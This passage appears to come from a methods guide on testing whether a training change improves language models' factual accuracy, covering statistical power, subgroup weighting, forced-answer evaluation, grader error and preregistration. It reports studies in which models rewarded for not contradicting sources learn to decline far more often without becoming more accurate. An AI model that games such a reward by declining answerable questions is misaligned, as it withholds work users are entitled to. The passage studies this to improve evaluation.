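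Small tests can miss real gains. With 200 questions and the same 12% rate of disagreement, a trial can reliably detect only gains of about 7 points or more, so finding "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the training had no effect. Verma describes an evaluation on 36 examples whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500. The problem is worse for subgroups, which have fewer questions. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with about 26 test items per language, does not rank systems by language, because two systems that disagreed on a quarter of the items would have to differ by 34 points to be ranked.

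Conflict questions have the same problem. If they make up 8% of the questions people ask, a random sample of 2,350 contains only about 188. If authorities are right on 70% of those, the remaining 56 or so are primary-right questions. The models will probably disagree often on these, since the objective is supposed to change those answers. At a disagreement rate of 40%, 56 questions are only enough to reliably detect a gain of about 24 points or more. The developer should therefore include many more conflict questions than a random sample would contain.

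| Group | Assumed share of real questions | Number in a random sample | Number in the trial | Smallest change the trial can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 92% | 2,162 | 2,350 | 1.8 points |
| Authority right | 5.6% | 132 | 320 | 10 points |
| Primary right | 2.4% | 56 | 320 | 10 points |
| Disputed | Left out of accuracy | – | 300 | – |

To get an overall result, the developer then weights each group by its share of real questions. Suppose accuracy rises by 0.5 points on agreement questions, falls by 4 on authority-right ones and rises by 25 on primary-right ones. The overall gain is

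0.92 × 0.5 − 0.056 × 4 + 0.024 × 25 = 0.84 points

Without weighting, the same answers would show a gain of 2.6 points, because primary-right questions are so common in the test. The shares used as weights should come from a sample of questions people have actually asked, since the overall figure is only as accurate as the weights.

Several things raise the required numbers, including random variation between training runs. In the example with 2,350 randomly chosen questions, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of 0.71 points. With six runs per version and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the total standard error rises to about 0.92 points, and the chance of detecting a 2-point gain drops from 80% to roughly 59%. Doubling both the questions and the runs would raise that chance to about 87%. These figures are slightly pessimistic because averaging several runs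 also removes some random disagreement between the versions.

A model may also tend to get questions from the same document or subject right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. Kotawala examined the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions. Assuming independent questions, the benchmark was too small to separate four of the pairs. After allowing for similarities within subjects, this rose to six. A developer who tests three results instead of one, such as overall accuracy and both conflict groups, needs about a third more questions to keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%.

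### Asking every question twice

Each version of the model should answer every question twice, once with permission to decline and once with an instruction to give its best answer and a probability. The second set of answers shows whether the model's knowledge has changed.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested a model both with and without the option to decline. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for any response that did not contradict a set of retrieved web pages, so "I don't know" earned the full reward. Training made the model much more cautious but not noticeably more accurate when it had to answer. On PopQA, a test of facts about often obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% when the model could decline, while accuracy when it had to answer rose only from 20.2% to 20.6%. On difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to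 28.3%, while forced-answer accuracy rose from 48.2% to 48.8%.

Two models can answer a similar share of questions correctly but hallucinate at different rates because one declines more often, as with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7% because Llama declined more often.

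The forced answers also let the developer compare error rates fairly when one version declines more questions than another. The developer sorts each version's answers from most to least confident, then plots the share that are wrong among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. If the trained model chooses to answer 680 of 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, the fair comparison is with the control's 680 most confident answers. If 200 of those are also wrong, training did no better than applying a confidence threshold to the control.

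Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models in this way in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, and the apparent benefit of the abstention reward TruthRL depended on the control. They trained three models with TruthRL and tested them on three sets of factual questions. On average, 26.9% of the answers these models gave were wrong. The untrained models were wrong 31.5% of the time when a small classifier used their internal activity to choose the same share of questions for them to answer. But models trained only to answer correctly, with the same kind of classifier choosing the questions, were wrong 26.0% of the time.

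Zhang and colleagues also found that about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the starting model had got wrong. The untrained models were equally good at choosing which questions to decline when they withheld answers that varied in meaning between attempts. TruthRL's remaining advantage over the untrained models came from answering more questions correctly, which ordinary accuracy training also achieves.

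### Checking the grader

A grader's mistakes can be larger than the gain being tested. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, first graded answers with a program that searched for matching words and refusal phrases. It was only 68.8% accurate and, for example, did not count "not a real syndrome" as a correct rejection of an invented disease. They replaced it with exact checks for simple facts and a language model for open-ended answers. The new grader agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 80 randomly chosen items. The reviewer was one of the researchers, and with so few items the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 86% to 97%.

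If a grader accepts a share x of wrong answers and rejects a share y of right ones, the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by 1 − x − y. For a grader with a 31.2% error rate in each direction, the multiplier is 0.38, so a real gain of 2 points would appear as 0.75 points.

Errors that affect one version more than another are worse because they can make a gain appear where there is none. Suppose both versions are 60% accurate, but the grader rejects 6% of the control's right answers and only 2% of the trained model's, perhaps because the control phrases them less directly. The trained model then appears 2.4 points better. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a similar effect from answer format. All 12 of their trained models appeared to lose about 3.0 points on commonsense questions, but the loss became a 1.7-point gain with a more constrained answer format.

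Agreement between a grader and a person also depends on what they have to decide. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested models on three-part questions with reference material that sometimes covered only some of the parts. He labelled samples of 30 parts by hand without seeing the grader model's verdicts. With a simple rubric, he and the grader agreed on 28 of the 30 parts, a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.89.

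He then added a category for correct answers that included an unsupported extra claim. On a new sample, agreement fell to 18 of 30 and kappa to 0.45. After he wrote clearer rules, agreement on a third sample was 20 of 30 and kappa was 0.52. Some of the disagreements were his own mistakes, so neither set of labels was a perfect standard. A developer who tested a grader only on "right or wrong" would not know how well it handled "right but overstated", a distinction that matters for claims with uncertain evidence.

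The choice of grader changed Mohammadi's comparison between models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, including its own, it scored 10 points higher on accuracy than Llama 3.1 8B, a barely statistically significant difference. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers, Haiku scored 2 points lower than Llama, a difference well within chance.

Checking every answer by hand would be expensive. Because the design is paired, people can instead check both answers to the roughly 282 questions on which the grader accepted one version's answer and rejected the other's, without knowing which version gave which answer. They should also check a random sample of the remaining questions.

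The developer should also use different graders for training and testing, as Zhang and colleagues did. Adding more graders helps less when they make similar errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors of nine leading models acting as judges were so similar that together the models were only about as useful as two independent judges.

### New questions, hidden questions and rules fixed in advance

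The developer needs questions written after the training data ends, because that data may include older tests. The answer key to a new question about an old fact won't be in the data, but the disputed fact and how the dispute ended may be. Questions about disputes that arose after the data ends avoid both problems. The model must answer them from the extracts, so they are the best test of how it weighs evidence, though they can't test what it learned in training.

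An outside organisation should keep the final questions hidden, run all the versions itself and return the results only once. If a developer could test 20 versions of a useless objective on the same 2,350 questions, the best would score about a point higher than the control by luck.

The developer should also publish the rules for success before seeing any results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom researchers otherwise have. She tested whether an irrelevant number pulls language models' estimates towards it, in 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, question and method of analysis. The results ranged from a strong pull towards the number to a strong push away from it, so a researcher could have picked a combination to support almost any conclusion. Her template covers experiments that study models' behaviour, but most of it suits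 a training trial as well. For this one, the published plan would include:

- the main measure, which is forced-answer accuracy weighted by real shares and averaged over all runs
- the smallest gain that counts as success, such as 2 points overall
- the rule for conflict questions, for example that the gain on primary-right questions must outweigh the loss on authority-right ones at their real shares
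- the exact instructions, the version of the grader, and the marks for declined, unreadable and partly correct answers
- the number of training runs, and every earlier experiment that influenced the plan

Kirouane and Petrocheilos set targets like this before the final stage of their training. The rate at which the model obeyed an instruction to think in English rose by 9.1 points but missed its target, and they reported it as a miss. Without the target, they could easily have presented it as a success.

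### What each outcome would show

The table compares a version trained with the new loss term with the version trained on the same documents without it.

| Forced-answer accuracy | Other results | What the outcome shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rises on agreement questions as well as overall | Fewer errors at the same share of questions answered | A gain in knowledge, or easier access to existing knowledge |
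| Unchanged | Stated probabilities are closer to the actual rates, but the error curve is the same | Better calibration, but no better separation of right answers from wrong ones |
| Unchanged | Fewer errors among the most confident answers | A better sense of which answers are wrong |
| Unchanged | More declined questions, with the same error curve | Only more caution |
| Rises on primary-right questions and falls on authority-right ones | Swapping the sources' names changes many answers | Only a changed source preference, which may raise or lower overall accuracy |
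| Rises on primary-right questions and holds steady on authority-right ones | Swapping the names changes few answers | Better judgement of evidence |
| Rises by the same amount with shuffled labels | – | An effect of training that has nothing to do with information about sources |

Real results will often be less clear. In the example above, accuracy rose by 25 points on primary-right questions and fell by 4 on authority-right ones. The rise is far larger than chance would produce. But authority-right questions are more common in real use, so a true fall of 11 points on them would cancel the 25-point rise. With 320 authority-right questions, the margin of error on the 4-point fall is about 7 points, so the trial can't quite rule out a fall that large. About 1,250 such questions would reduce the margin to 3.5 points, enough to show that the model had become more accurate on conflict questions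 overall.
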